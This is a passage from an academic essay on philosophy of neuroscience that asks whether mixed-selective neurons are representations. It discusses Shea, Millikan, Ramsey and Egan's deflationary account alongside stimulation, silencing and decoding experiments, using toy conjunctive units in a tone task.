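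Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) bases content on both a system's history and the explanation of how it performs its task. A system has a task function if it produces an outcome robustly across a range of circumstances, and if a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised that outcome because of its consequences. The system's internal states must also have an exploitable relation to the world, which can be a correlation or a structural correspondence. A state's content comes from the relation that directly explains how the system performs its task. For example, a cell in a frog's brain correlates with small dark moving things, but this helps to feed the frog only because such things are usually flies. The cell therefore represents flies, because its correlation with flies directly explains how the frog gets fed.

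Rosa Cao's *Putting representations to use* (2022) also treats representation as a functional role that has to help explain what a system does. She thinks Ramsey dismissed receptors too quickly. But Cao accepts that scientists sometimes use "representation" as shorthand for causal intermediaries that may have no content, as Ward notes in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026).

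### One conjunctive unit and its readout

In the tone task, the correct choice earns a large reward when the tone is high in a block that favours the right (x = 1, y = 1) or low in a block that favours the left (x = 0, y = 0). Suppose an animal learns to hurry on these trials and respond slowly on the others. The readout that controls hurrying receives x, y and the activity h of an AND unit, and after learning it computes 1 − x − y + 2h. The animal hurries if this total is above one half.

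The unit is normally active only in (1, 1). The table shows what would happen if it were active or silent in each condition.

| Condition (x, y) | Correct response | Total if h is active | Total if h is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Hurry | 3: hurries | 1: hurries |
| (1, 0) | Take time | 2: hurries (wrong) | 0: takes time |
| (0, 1) | Take time | 2: hurries (wrong) | 0: takes time |
| (1, 1) | Hurry | 1: hurries | −1: takes time (wrong) |

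On Millikan's account, the unit's content, if it has any, is that the correct choice is well rewarded, because that is all the consumer needs. The animal hurries whenever the unit is active, and hurrying is the correct response in (0, 0) as well as in (1, 1). The unit's responses would instead suggest that its activity represents a high tone in a block that favours the right.

The two readings differ on what counts as an error. If noise makes the unit fire in (0, 0), it misrepresents the tone and the block on the first reading but is accurate on the second. Firing in (1, 0) is an error on both. The consumer therefore provides a standard of error independent of the unit's tuning, which a recording alone did not provide.

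It is less clear that the unit itself has the function. The connection weight of 2 plausibly has one, because learning set it to that value to reduce mistakes. But the weight is the same on every trial, so it cannot represent anything about the current trial. It falls under what Ramsey calls tacit know-how.

On Millikan's account, the unit can be a representation only if selection or learning shaped the producer as well as the consumer. If the unit's input connections are random and fixed, neither process shaped it to fire in (1, 1), though the whole layer might have the function of supplying varied responses. Shea's account gives stronger support for calling the unit a representation in this small network. Without the unit, the total in (1, 1) would be −1 and the animal would wrongly take its time, so the unit's correlation with that condition helps to explain the animal's success.

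In a network with hundreds of mixed units, where no single unit contributes much to the sum, we would cite the population's pattern or the readout's total in the explanation instead. Learning has adjusted the total to match the reward, and the system that controls movement uses it. Both Millikan and Shea could say that the total represents the correct choice as bringing a large reward, and that it misrepresents the reward when the animal hurries for a small one.

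### Carrying information, being usable and being used

Scientists often mean something weaker than this by "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, including Cao, distinguishes three levels at which researchers speak of representations.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and every mixed-selective unit is a representation. This level doesn't allow for misrepresentation. For example, someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of an object, but their visual system carries as much information about the object's location as before.

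At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that the system could use, or both. The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process that output further before a simple readout could extract the information. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to read out from a rat's brain but irrelevant to finding food. Usability also depends on the user. For example, an encrypted file is usable only by someone who can decrypt it.

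Goals allow for errors at this level. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, the area represents "face or outlet". If the area's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation.

Level 3 requires actual use, meaning that the state affects behaviour or another part of the system. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits different research. They also polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference. Some visitors thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, but none reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but the pattern suggests that evidence of use is harder to get than evidence of information.

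Random expansion shows how much the choice of level matters. Before learning, a randomly connected unit carries information in a format that a readout could use for tasks the animal may never face. The unit can qualify as a representation at Level 2 but not at Level 3. If a readout later gives it a large weight, it qualifies at both levels, although its responses have not changed. It could lose its Level 3 status if the animal forgot the task. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone memorises the sound of a foreign phrase and only later learns to understand it. They regard Level 3's exclusion of such states as a drawback.

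They also think that having many useful notions of representation gives less force to the question of which states are really representations. Ramsey would disagree, since his challenge is about that question. They still accept that content involves more than causal mediation. For example, a stroke could change how a frog catches prey, and so could stimulation that made the frog hallucinate a worm, but only the stimulation would change the behavior through content.

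### What has to be added to causal use

If use means only a causal effect that helps a system do its job, a gun's firing pin counts as a representation. Use-based accounts therefore need a further condition to exclude such cases.

Use-based accounts could require several consumers to draw on the same state, but an older car engine is a counterexample. Its camshaft opens the valves and turns the distributor that times the sparks, and both work properly only if the camshaft's position matches the pistons' positions. Most people would still say that the camshaft transmits motion and represents nothing.

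Another possible condition is that the system uses the state when its target is absent, which Gładziejewski also requires of structural representations. A memory of a bagel meets this condition, and so does a rat's use of place cells to compare routes before it moves. But a slow-burning fuse also continues the match's effect after the match has gone out, so it matters what the system does with the state while the target is absent.

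The third possibility is that content explains mistakes. When a hand closes on empty air, Baker and colleagues look for an internal state whose effects would have been appropriate if an object had been there. This is a good way to look for misrepresentations, but it does not exclude relays. If a worn part releases the firing pin by itself, the gun fires as if someone had pulled the trigger. If the belt that drives a camshaft slips, the valves and the sparks are both timed as if the pistons were in a different position.

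The conditions are more convincing together. The camshaft always affects the valves in the same way, and no new process can start to use it. Suppose instead that the total in the tone task made an animal hurry when it was hungry but not when it was full, made it more willing to wait for a delayed reward, and later guided a choice between two tasks. If the total were wrong, the animal would make several kinds of mistake, and each response would have been appropriate if the reward had been good. Each new use would add a causal link, but the content would stay the same and would help to predict the next use. The difference from the camshaft may still be one of degree.

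*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also connects these issues with generalisation and prediction. On its approach, a system implements a computation if interventions on the system's parts have the effects expected from that computation. The AND unit passes this test because silencing it in (1, 1) makes the animal take its time, as it should if the algorithm's "both" variable switched from true to false. The firing pin would also pass, with the simpler algorithm "if the trigger moves, fire". An intervention that produces the expected effect in a familiar case is therefore weaker evidence than one whose effects in new cases follow from the proposed content.

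Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey, in a 2026 paper, similarly demand evidence of how higher-level computations consume a state. For the total in the tone task, that might mean showing that the animal compares the total with a remembered estimate of another option's reward. Evidence that the total makes the animal hurry would not be enough.

In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa defends inferring unobserved states, a form of reasoning called abduction, against the psychologist B. F. Skinner's complaint that psychologists invent ideas "at will from the behavior to be explained". Aizawa replies that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used abduction in their Nobel Prize-winning work on the nerve impulse, so scientists cannot object to it in general.

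He also describes how inferences from behaviour can work together with recordings. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps to explain how they find their way through mazes. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded hippocampal cells that seemed to represent a rat's position. Skinner's complaint resembles the worry about choosing a conjunction to fit a unit's responses after recording them. Tolman's proposal avoids that worry because it came before the recordings. Behaviour could similarly suggest in advance which conjunction an animal needs to track, and recordings could then show whether any population of neurons tracks it.

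This would improve the evidence about mixed units, but Ramsey's question would remain, because a causal mediator can also be an unobserved state that explains behaviour. Aizawa leaves open the limits of abduction and exactly how scientists should coordinate the two kinds of evidence.

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues more generally that neural states meet Ramsey's job description. The world has far too many possible states for a system to memorise a response to each, so intelligent behaviour requires internal states that reflect the world's structure. This argument supports counting populations as representations when their geometry allows them to generalise. It gives less support to counting a population with a separate unit for every combination, which is closer to the memorising that Poldrack thinks must fail.

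### Units that combine a stimulus with an action

Some mixed units respond to a combination of what an animal perceives and what it is about to do. For example, a unit might be active only when a tone is high and the animal is about to go right. Its activity could describe the tone, command the movement, do both or do neither. Most accounts of representation are about descriptions, so Ward asks what would make a command-like state a representation.

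She calls a state that reliably produces one specific behaviour a trigger, and regards triggers as the counterparts of receptors. A motoneuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but calling its firing the command "contract!" explains nothing more. By contrast, the same state in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, may lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object's shape and how slippery it is. Saying that the state represents grasping explains how the monkey gets the same result in varying conditions.

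Ward counts a command-like state as a representation if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could contribute to that outcome through different behaviours. "Specific" means, roughly, that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. The parts of the cerebellum that keep an animal balanced help it throw a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they contribute to many other actions in the same way.

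An experimenter could test the tone unit by blocking the animal's usual path to the right. If the same activity then led the animal around the obstacle, it would be a candidate for representing the goal. If it only made the animal turn its head to the right, it would be a trigger. If the unit were one of hundreds feeding a readout, it would probably fail the specificity requirement, because a small change in its activity would hardly affect where the animal went, though the population as a whole might still pass.

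Ward acknowledges that the account depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A motoneuron contacts its muscle at many points, and a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, so an opponent could find several "behaviours" in either. She suggests two replies. One is to let the explanatory context decide, which would make whether a state is a representation depend on the context too. The other is to count behaviours as different only if a consumer treats them differently, although she thinks this could be circular.

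The problem also affects simple machines. The spring in a door closer shuts the door from any angle and against different amounts of wind. Whether the spring represents a closed door depends on whether these are different behaviours or one behaviour at different speeds.

Ward admits that her account would reject many of the commands that neuroscientists attribute to brain states. It also allows a state to be both descriptive and directive. A unit that combines a tone with a movement could therefore be descriptive, directive, or both, but its correlation with the movement is not enough to make it directive.

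### What the main tests can show

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The activity contains the information in a form the decoder can use | Whether anything in the brain uses it |
| Information shared by stimulus, response and choice | The response varies with both the stimulus and the choice | Whether the response affects the choice |
| Error trials | The information is weaker when behaviour goes wrong | Whether its weakness caused the error |
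| Silencing | The behaviour depends on the activity | What the activity contributes |
| Stimulation | Changing the activity changes the behaviour | Whether the effect works through content |

Decoding is the easiest of these methods and the least direct test of use. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that successful decoding does not show that information is in a format the brain uses, or even could use. They recommend linking decoders to behaviour, and describe a study by Mark Williams and colleagues as one of the earliest signs that some decodable information does not guide behaviour.

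In that study, people in a brain scanner judged the shapes of objects. Both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects, contained information about the shape's category. This information was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones only in the lateral occipital complex.

The study is evidence that a decoder's measure of the information in an area does not always predict how well people perform. It does not show that the brain ignored the information in early visual cortex. The lateral occipital complex receives much of its visual input through that area, so people probably could not have done the task without it. If their errors arose at a later stage, the early information would have been equally good on correct and incorrect trials.

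The second test in the table checks for information about a stimulus that also predicts the animal's choice, which Stefano Panzeri and colleagues (2017) call intersection information. This is hard to establish because a choice usually depends on the stimulus, so any unit that tracks the stimulus will predict the choice to some extent.

Suppose an animal sees one of two equally likely stimuli and chooses correctly on 80 per cent of trials. Two units each indicate the correct stimulus on 80 per cent of trials, so each carries 0.28 bits of information about it. Unit A's mistakes are independent of the animal's, while unit B makes its mistakes on the same trials as the animal. Unit A matches the choice on 68 per cent of trials and unit B on all of them. Among trials with the same stimulus, unit A no longer predicts the choice at all, but unit B still predicts it perfectly.

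Unit B is the better candidate for a state that the animal uses, but it might only receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Evidence that its activity changes before the decision would count against this, though an earlier common cause could still produce both the activity and the decision.

Error trials raise similar doubts. *Intrinsic neuronal dynamics predict distinct functional roles during working memory* reports recordings from monkeys that had to indicate which item had changed colour. During the delay before the change, a decoder identified the relevant item less well from lateral prefrontal activity when the monkeys later chose the wrong location (p = 0.035). The frontal eye field showed a similar trend, and the LIP data were too noisy to interpret. The study concludes that the prefrontal activity is relevant to behaviour. But a lapse of attention could explain both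 the weaker information and the error, as it could for the drop in dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found.

### Stimulating and silencing the motion area

Direct interventions can rule out some of these alternatives. The classic example is an experiment that Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome published in 1990. Monkeys watched a field of moving dots, some of which moved together in one of two opposite directions, and reported that direction with an eye movement. The researchers put an electrode in the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons respond best to a particular direction of motion, and measured which direction the neurons near the electrode preferred. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through the electrode while the dots were moving.

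The current reliably affected the monkeys' choices at about half of the sites. The effect was almost always a shift toward the neurons' preferred direction, as if more dots had been moving that way. This is more informative than a change in behaviour alone, because the neurons' responses to real motion predicted which errors the monkeys would make.

The current might still have triggered a particular eye movement without affecting the monkeys' estimate of the motion. A later experiment by Nichols and Newsome (2002), which Baker and colleagues cite as evidence that MT represents motion, makes this less likely. The monkeys could report any direction, and stimulation often led them to report one between the dots' direction and the neurons' preferred direction. Jennifer Groh, Richard Born and Newsome had found in 1997 that stimulating MT also affects the eye movements monkeys use to follow a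 moving target.

MT therefore seems to have more than one consumer, and assuming that its activity represents motion explains the errors in both judging motion and following it. This is fairly good evidence that the activity is a representation. Ramsey could still describe MT as a relay with many settings and several outputs, but he would have to add a separate link for each use.

Silencing neurons can show that recordings from them were misleading. Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) compared two brain areas, MT and LIP, while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. LIP neurons predicted the monkeys' choices much more strongly than MT neurons. But inactivating parts of MT with a drug severely impaired the judgements, while inactivating parts of LIP had no measurable effect. Inactivating LIP did affect which targets the monkeys selected in a separate task with no correct answer, so the drug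 was working there.

The monkeys apparently did not need the information about their decisions that LIP contained. They may still normally use it, since another area may be able to take over when LIP is inactivated. But Yang Zhou and David Freedman (2019) found that inactivating LIP impaired visual decisions, especially when the stimulus was in the affected part of the visual field. LIP's contribution evidently depends on the task and on where the stimulus appears, so an area may be important for one decision and only carry information about another.

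### Stimulating mixed-selective cells

Stimulation works well in MT because neurons with similar preferred directions are close together, so one electrode can activate many of them at once. In other brain areas, neighbouring neurons are often less alike. Poldrack notes, for instance, that adjacent hippocampal place cells do not necessarily respond to nearby places.

Suppose a readout gives all its inputs weights of the same size but random signs. Stimulating 100 units with positive weights changes the readout's total by 100 times as much as stimulating one of them. If an electrode stimulates 100 units regardless of sign, most of their effects cancel. The total then typically changes by only about 10 times the effect of one unit, and it is as likely to fall as to rise. Stimulating a single unit has a predictable effect only if the experimenter knows its weight, and that effect may be too small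 to detect.

A unit's tuning does not reveal its weight in a readout. The AND unit has a weight of 2 in the readout for hurrying but −2 in the readout that learned XOR, so stimulating it would push the two readouts in opposite directions. The effect on behaviour also depends on the condition. With the readout for hurrying, activating the unit changes the animal's response in (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not in (0, 0), where the animal hurries anyway. An experimenter who averaged over all four conditions could easily underestimate the unit's effect.

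Newer methods can stimulate chosen cells even when they are scattered. In two-photon holographic optogenetics, researchers make neurons sensitive to light, record their responses and then direct laser light at selected ones. James Marshel and colleagues (2019) used this method in mice that had learned to distinguish the orientations of visual patterns. Stimulating groups of neurons that preferred one orientation made the mice respond as they did when shown that orientation. The stimulation also activated other neurons with related preferences, so the experimenters controlled where the activity began but did not fully control how it spread.

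Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) used the same approach on place cells in mice running through a virtual environment. Activating a small number of cells that normally respond at behaviourally important locations changed what the mice did in a spatial memory task. An electrode would have stimulated neighbouring cells too. The result supports the view that place cells help to guide behaviour, but it does not show what each cell in the group contributes.

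Henry Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) measured how many neurons must be stimulated before a mouse notices. In the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, the threshold was about 14 neurons, and performance stopped improving at about 37. Activating the chosen neurons also inhibited others nearby. The mice had learned to report any activation, which is easier than responding to a particular content. The numbers will differ between areas and tasks, but they make it less surprising that stimulating a single cortical neuron usually has little effect.

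The same method could test conjunctive cells. An experimenter could select scattered neurons that respond to a high tone in a block that favours the right, and stimulate them together when the tone is high but the block favours the left. If the animal hurried, that would show the group has a causal role, though its weights in one readout could explain the effect. The evidence would be stronger if the animal also waited longer for a delayed reward and preferred this trial to one with a known small reward, without any training on those choices under stimulation. The errors would then fit one false estimate of the reward, and there would be a better case that the group represents the reward than that any single cell does.

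## Content as an explanatory gloss

Suppose such an experiment succeeded. A researcher could report the result entirely in causal terms, describing which conditions normally activate the cells and how their activity affects behaviour. The philosopher Frances Egan thinks a complete report of this kind would explain everything a science of the mind has to explain. In her view, adding that the cells represent a large reward would only give readers a useful informal description, which she calls a gloss.

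### Mathematical and cognitive content

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan (2014) starts with a machine that adds. A physical system adds if someone can map its states to numbers so that the states mapped to n and m cause it to enter the state mapped to n + m. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan (2020) divides this mapping into two functions. A realization function picks out the causally relevant states and leaves out other physical detail. An interpretation function then assigns those states their contents, which are numbers in the case of the adding machine.

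Egan calls contents of this sort mathematical. One example is from David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early mechanism takes the brightness at each point of an image and calculates how it changes across the image. The mechanism computes a well-understood function, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, and would compute the same function if it were part of the auditory system. Another is from Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the target is at (30, 10) and the hand is at (5, −20), the hand has to move by (25, 30). A sailor who knew the positions of the ship and some buried treasure relative to the home port could plot a course with the same subtraction.

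Egan's "theory proper" specifies the function, the algorithm and the structures that carry it out. It also has an ecological component, which consists of general facts about the organism's normal surroundings. For example, sharp changes in brightness often coincide with the edges of objects, which is why computing Marr's function helps an animal see.

Egan places cognitive contents, such as "edge" and "position of the hand", in the gloss. They connect the mathematics with the ability researchers set out to explain, and they help people follow what happens inside the mechanism. They also allow for error. If a shadow in dim light triggers the response that edges normally cause, the mechanism is still computing its usual function, but it misrepresents the shadow as an edge, relative to the task of seeing what is where.

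Several contents may fit the same state, and Egan thinks the choice between them depends on the theorist's purposes. Someone who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment may say that a cell represents flies, while someone who studies how the frog's visual system works may prefer to say that it represents small dark moving things.

Egan is a realist about vehicles and their causal roles, which she thinks exist whether or not anyone interprets them. She compares vehicles to genes, which biologists group by their effects while ignoring some of the underlying chemistry. She is also a realist about the correlations between vehicles and conditions in the world, but she denies that any of this amounts to a special relation of representing. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, her 2025 book, she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content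 or none, and that people always attribute content for some purpose.

This applies even to mathematical content, since Egan sees little point in asking whether a neural structure really represents a particular vector. In the review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) explains the idea using Egan's analogy with measurement. Someone who says an object has a mass of seven grams uses the number seven to place the mass on a scale, but the object has no meaningful relation to the number. Orlandi reasonably asks whether mathematical content is then content at all.

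In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff challenges the realist half of the account. He says that discussions of neural computation rely on idealised models, which he thinks cannot be literally true of brains. Egan maintains that some physical systems literally compute. But the real shapes of gain fields vary more than any one formula allows, so she would probably have to say that neurons compute the product approximately.

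### A gain-field unit and a randomly wired unit

In the basis-function model of parietal cortex, a unit multiplies a function of retinal position by a function of eye position. On Egan's account, the theory proper specifies this multiplication. Its ecological component adds that one factor normally depends on where the target's image falls on the retina and the other on where the eyes point.

A gloss is easy to supply, because reaching for a cup depends on both retinal position and eye position. The gloss can also change with the question. A researcher explaining the unit's tuning might say that it represents retinal position scaled by eye position. Someone explaining how the hand reaches the cup might say that the unit helps to represent where the cup is. The unit's firing rate does not determine which content is correct, and Egan doesn't think there is a single correct one.

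Now suppose that random wiring has given a unit three inputs in a version of the tone task that includes a light. As before, x is 1 when the tone is high and y is 1 when the block favours the right. Let z be 1 when the light is on. The unit follows this rule:

h = 1 if 0.7x − 0.4y + 0.5z > 0.6, and h = 0 otherwise

The unit is active in three of the eight conditions: (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). In words, it is active when the tone is high and either the block favours the left or the light is on. This rule is as exact as the gain-field formula, but putting it into words does not help anyone understand what the animal is doing.

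Egan's work suggests two ways to gloss such a unit. One is to give it a proximal content, which concerns something close to the mechanism instead of an object in the world. She says a theorist may do this when the causes of a state are "too disjunctive". The random unit could then represent that its weighted input is above 0.6.

The other option is to invent a word. Egan imagines two identical visual mechanisms on different planets, one of which tracks edges and the other shadows. A textbook for both planets uses the word "edgedows" for what the mechanisms represent. The new word is scientifically respectable, but readers on Earth need an appendix to work out how anyone sees an edge. On this view, the lack of an everyday word for what a unit responds to is inconvenient, but it does not show that the unit differs in kind from an edge detector.

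Whether the system uses the unit matters more. Egan thinks a theorist is justified in assigning a cognitive content only if they can explain how the system uses the state in exercising the ability in question. Even an invented word would be unjustified if no readout gives the random unit any weight. But if learning gives it a large weight, a theorist can explain how its activity in those three conditions helps the animal respond correctly, which makes a clumsy gloss legitimate. In a population of hundreds of units, a gloss on the readout's total would usually be more helpful.

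It is less clear whether a unit without a gloss is a representation. Egan says that states function as representations if and only if an interpretation function assigns them contents. In the adding machine, those contents are numbers. If numbers are enough, the random unit represents the value of a function of its inputs, whether or not anything uses it. But Egan also says that connectionist models posit representations if they assign contents to patterns of hidden-unit activity "in an appropriate gloss". By that standard, the random unit is not a representation until a theorist has a reason to gloss it. Either way, no further fact about the unit would show that it was non-representational rather than just hard to gloss.

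The example assumes that we know the unit's inputs, but we rarely know a recorded neuron's inputs. The equation r = a + bx + cy + dxy relates a neuron's firing to the experimenter's variables, not to the signals that reach its synapses. A neuron with a large interaction term may be copying the response of another neuron that has one. The fitted equation therefore belongs to the ecological component, and researchers need other evidence to find out which function the neuron itself computes.

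### How Egan responds to Ramsey

Egan's 2020 paper takes five conditions from Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* and responds to each.

| Ramsey's condition on an account of mental representation | Egan's response |
|---|---|
| Mental representations should function much as familiar representations do | Accepts it in a loose sense: once a state has an assigned content, we can regard it as standing in for something |
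| Their content should be causally relevant to what they do | Rejects it: content helps to describe a state's causal role but does not explain it |
| The account should not make almost everything a representation | Sees no threat, because she offers no general theory of representation |
| The account should not presuppose abilities such as understanding | Accepts it: the processes in the theory proper are not sensitive to content |
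| The account should not explain representation away | Challenges it |

Egan challenges the last condition by a comparison with biology. Biochemists explained life by molecular processes, and to anyone who believed in a vital force, what needed explaining seemed to have disappeared. Egan thinks a successful explanation of how minds represent will have the same effect. The explanation must at some point stop using the notions of representation and content, and what remains may look like "mere causal relays". The gloss then connects the explanation with the thoughts and perceptions that people recognise in themselves.

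Egan thereby concedes much of Ramsey's case. He argues that calling a receptor a representation adds nothing to the explanation of how it works, and she says the same about every inner state, including the maps and models that Ramsey accepts as representations. But she rejects his demand that a representation have a distinctive job, so she does not try to answer his challenge in his own terms. For Ramsey, a representation differs from a relay in what it does, whereas for Egan it differs because someone has assigned it a content.

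An engineer could also gloss the movement of a firing pin as "someone has pulled the trigger". Egan sets such cases aside because she asks only what it is for something to function as a representation in an explanation of a cognitive ability. Her best reason for this restriction is probably that people already describe seeing and remembering as getting things right or wrong about the world, and nobody describes firing a gun that way. But that reason concerns what researchers want to explain, and it does not identify any difference between the pin and a neuron.

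### Finding vehicles without assigning contents

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. They point out that, to find a vehicle, researchers look for neural activity that correlates with an experimental variable and provisionally treat the activity as representing that variable. The researchers then revise the vehicle, the content and the proposed function together, and may switch from firing rates to spike timing, or from single cells to populations. Since contents guide the search, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to leave them out of the theory. They suspect that Egan's view will turn into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and contents.

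Mixed-selective populations are a good example for those who treat content as an explanatory gloss. Mante and colleagues had reason to pick out the directions for motion and colour in prefrontal activity only because they were looking for activity that varied with those variables.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that experimental variables are not contents. They help determine which content a theorist assigns, and their relation to the vehicle is part of the theory proper. A provisional content can also act as a placeholder while the theory is incomplete, but this does not make it part of the finished theory. She gives a similar reply to William Bechtel, who argued that researchers studying place cells wanted to find out what the cells represent. Egan thinks the researchers' real achievement was to specify the conditions the cells respond to and the cells' role in controlling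 behaviour.

Egan's reply works for the motion direction, because finding it requires only a record of how the dots moved on each trial. The choice of variables is harder to separate from researchers' interests. The XOR unit in the tone task is mixed for tone and block but pure for reward size, and a researcher who chooses reward as the variable probably does so because of what the animal wants. If such interests determine where one vehicle ends and another begins, they affect the part of the theory that Egan takes to be real. She could still say that interests affect which causal structures scientists study but don't create those structures.

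### Face cells and the case for explanatory content

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's standards and argues that some research meets them. By those standards, content belongs in the theory proper only if scientists use it to tell states apart and a natural relation, rather than convenience, determines it. Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of macaque cells that respond to faces.

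Chang and Tsao used 200 photographs to develop a way of describing faces with 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell had its own list of 50 numbers, called its axis, and its response depended on the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the numbers multiplied pair by pair. If we simplify to one number for shape and one for appearance, a face might be (3, 1). A cell with the axis (2, 0) would then give 6, and a cell with the axis (0, 2) would give 2. Both cells compute a dot product, but the first responds only to shape and the second only to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that, since the mathematical function is the same, Chang and Tsao distinguish the two types of cell by their content.

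Egan could say that dot products with different axes are different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this and replies that no mathematical principle determines a cell's axis, and that researchers find it by observing how the cell responds to external features. That is true, but Egan's ecological component already includes facts about what cells respond to, so Heemskerk needs a further reason to call these facts content.

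Heemskerk ties a neuron's content to what the rest of the brain can decode. If a neuron fired at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but downstream neurons treated any rate above 50 as 50, an experimenter could use the neuron to tell the colours apart but the animal could not. The difference would therefore not be part of the neuron's content. If the brain can decode a content, changing that content would alter either how well the animal performs a task or how it does the task. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what they themselves could decode, using about 200 cells, and that their hypothesis about the brain needs further tests.

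The face cells resemble mixed units in that their features have no everyday names. Each cell responded to about six dimensions on average, and a single dimension could combine changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Heemskerk prefers technical descriptions like these because they specify exactly what a cell responds to, and he is willing to treat "face" as a mere gloss. On his view, the lack of an everyday description is no reason to deny that the random unit is a representation. The decoding requirement is a greater obstacle, because a readout that receives only a weighted sum may be unable to recover what any one unit contributed.

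Heemskerk's requirement improves on covariation by ruling out information that the animal cannot use. It is weaker as an answer to Ramsey, because downstream neurons count as decoding a difference if they respond to it in a suitably systematic way, and a causal mediator can also pass on a systematic difference.

### Whether deflation leads to elimination

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that covariation cannot give a state content, even if the state has the biological function of responding to what it covaries with. They call this the hard problem of content. As Egan describes their position, the problem leaves three options: give up content, hope to explain it naturalistically in some other way, or accept it as a basic feature of the world. Hutto and Myin give up content, while Egan proposes to keep it but confine it to the gloss. In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*,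 Hutto and Myin respond that this proposal undercuts the main motivation for positing mental representations.

Ramsey (2021) similarly argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary accounts either fail to capture scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism, the view that science should do without representations. Orlandi agrees with him that uncertainty about content does not support Egan. We may be unable to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it does not follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Orlandi compares the neurons to an aneroid barometer, which can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and where.

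The comparison with a barometer helps with a gain-field unit, because the unit's role in reaching limits what anyone could sensibly take it to represent. It helps less with the random unit. Someone reads a barometer for a purpose, and a realist would have to find a corresponding user for the random unit.

Egan comes close to eliminativism. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, quotes her as granting that eliminativists are right in a sense, because representation and content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic explanation. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that anyone has to choose between the scientific picture of the mind and the everyday one. Her remaining disagreement with Hutto and Myin is largely about whether scientists need the gloss to show that their mechanisms explain seeing or reaching. They plausibly do need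 it for gain-field units. For a random unit that contributes little to any ability, the gloss has nothing to connect the unit to, and Egan and the eliminativists could describe it in the same way.

### What scientists do with the word

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond would prefer philosophers to ask what talk of representation does for science before they ask what representation is. He thinks such talk helps scientists project the structure of one domain onto another. For example, someone who found a computer on a beach might treat its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and part of its circuitry as an AND gate, and then use logic to model how the circuits affect one another.

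The domain need not be mathematical. The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, by the irregularity in the moon's motion that it reproduces, using the heavens as a model of the gears. This method works whether or not the gears represent the moon in a philosopher's sense.

Calling a neuron an AND unit is a projection of the same kind. It helps researchers predict what will happen if they silence the neuron or change one of its inputs. Projecting the task onto the random unit helps much less, because the unit's rule doesn't correspond to any simpler structure in the task. Richmond's proposal explains why talk of representation is more useful for some mixed units than for others, without supplying the job description Ramsey asked for.

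Luis Favela and Edouard Machery studied how researchers apply the word "representation" in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). In four experiments, 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers read short descriptions of brain activity and judged whether "representation" and alternatives such as "responding" and "processing" applied. Neuroscientists and psychologists were generally not confident about whether the activity was a representation, and participants tended to prefer causal descriptions. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery conclude that these scientists are committed to the importance of representations but do not really know what the word means.

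The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. A doctor who hesitates over a two-line description of a patient may understand the disease well but want more information. If a state is a representation partly because later processes use it, then it is right to hesitate over a description that covers only what activates a neuron.

Favela and Machery have since become more tolerant. The host of a 2025 podcast from The Transmitter says they later suggested that varied uses of "representation" might be acceptable and might even help researchers in different disciplines communicate. Krakauer calls this "a sad fate" for such an important concept. The Transmitter's group essay *What are we talking about?* recommends cataloguing the word's senses, from simple correlation to a model that works without input from the world, so that scientists can say which one they mean.

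In *'Neuronal representation' is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa (2026) argue that nobody can remove the ambiguity yet. Scientists use the concept to explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory, but they do not know what successful explanations will look like or whether single neurons, networks or something else will matter most. For example, neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why pressing on a closed eye produces flashes. Scientists say these neurons represent only light because only the response to light has an accepted connection with seeing.

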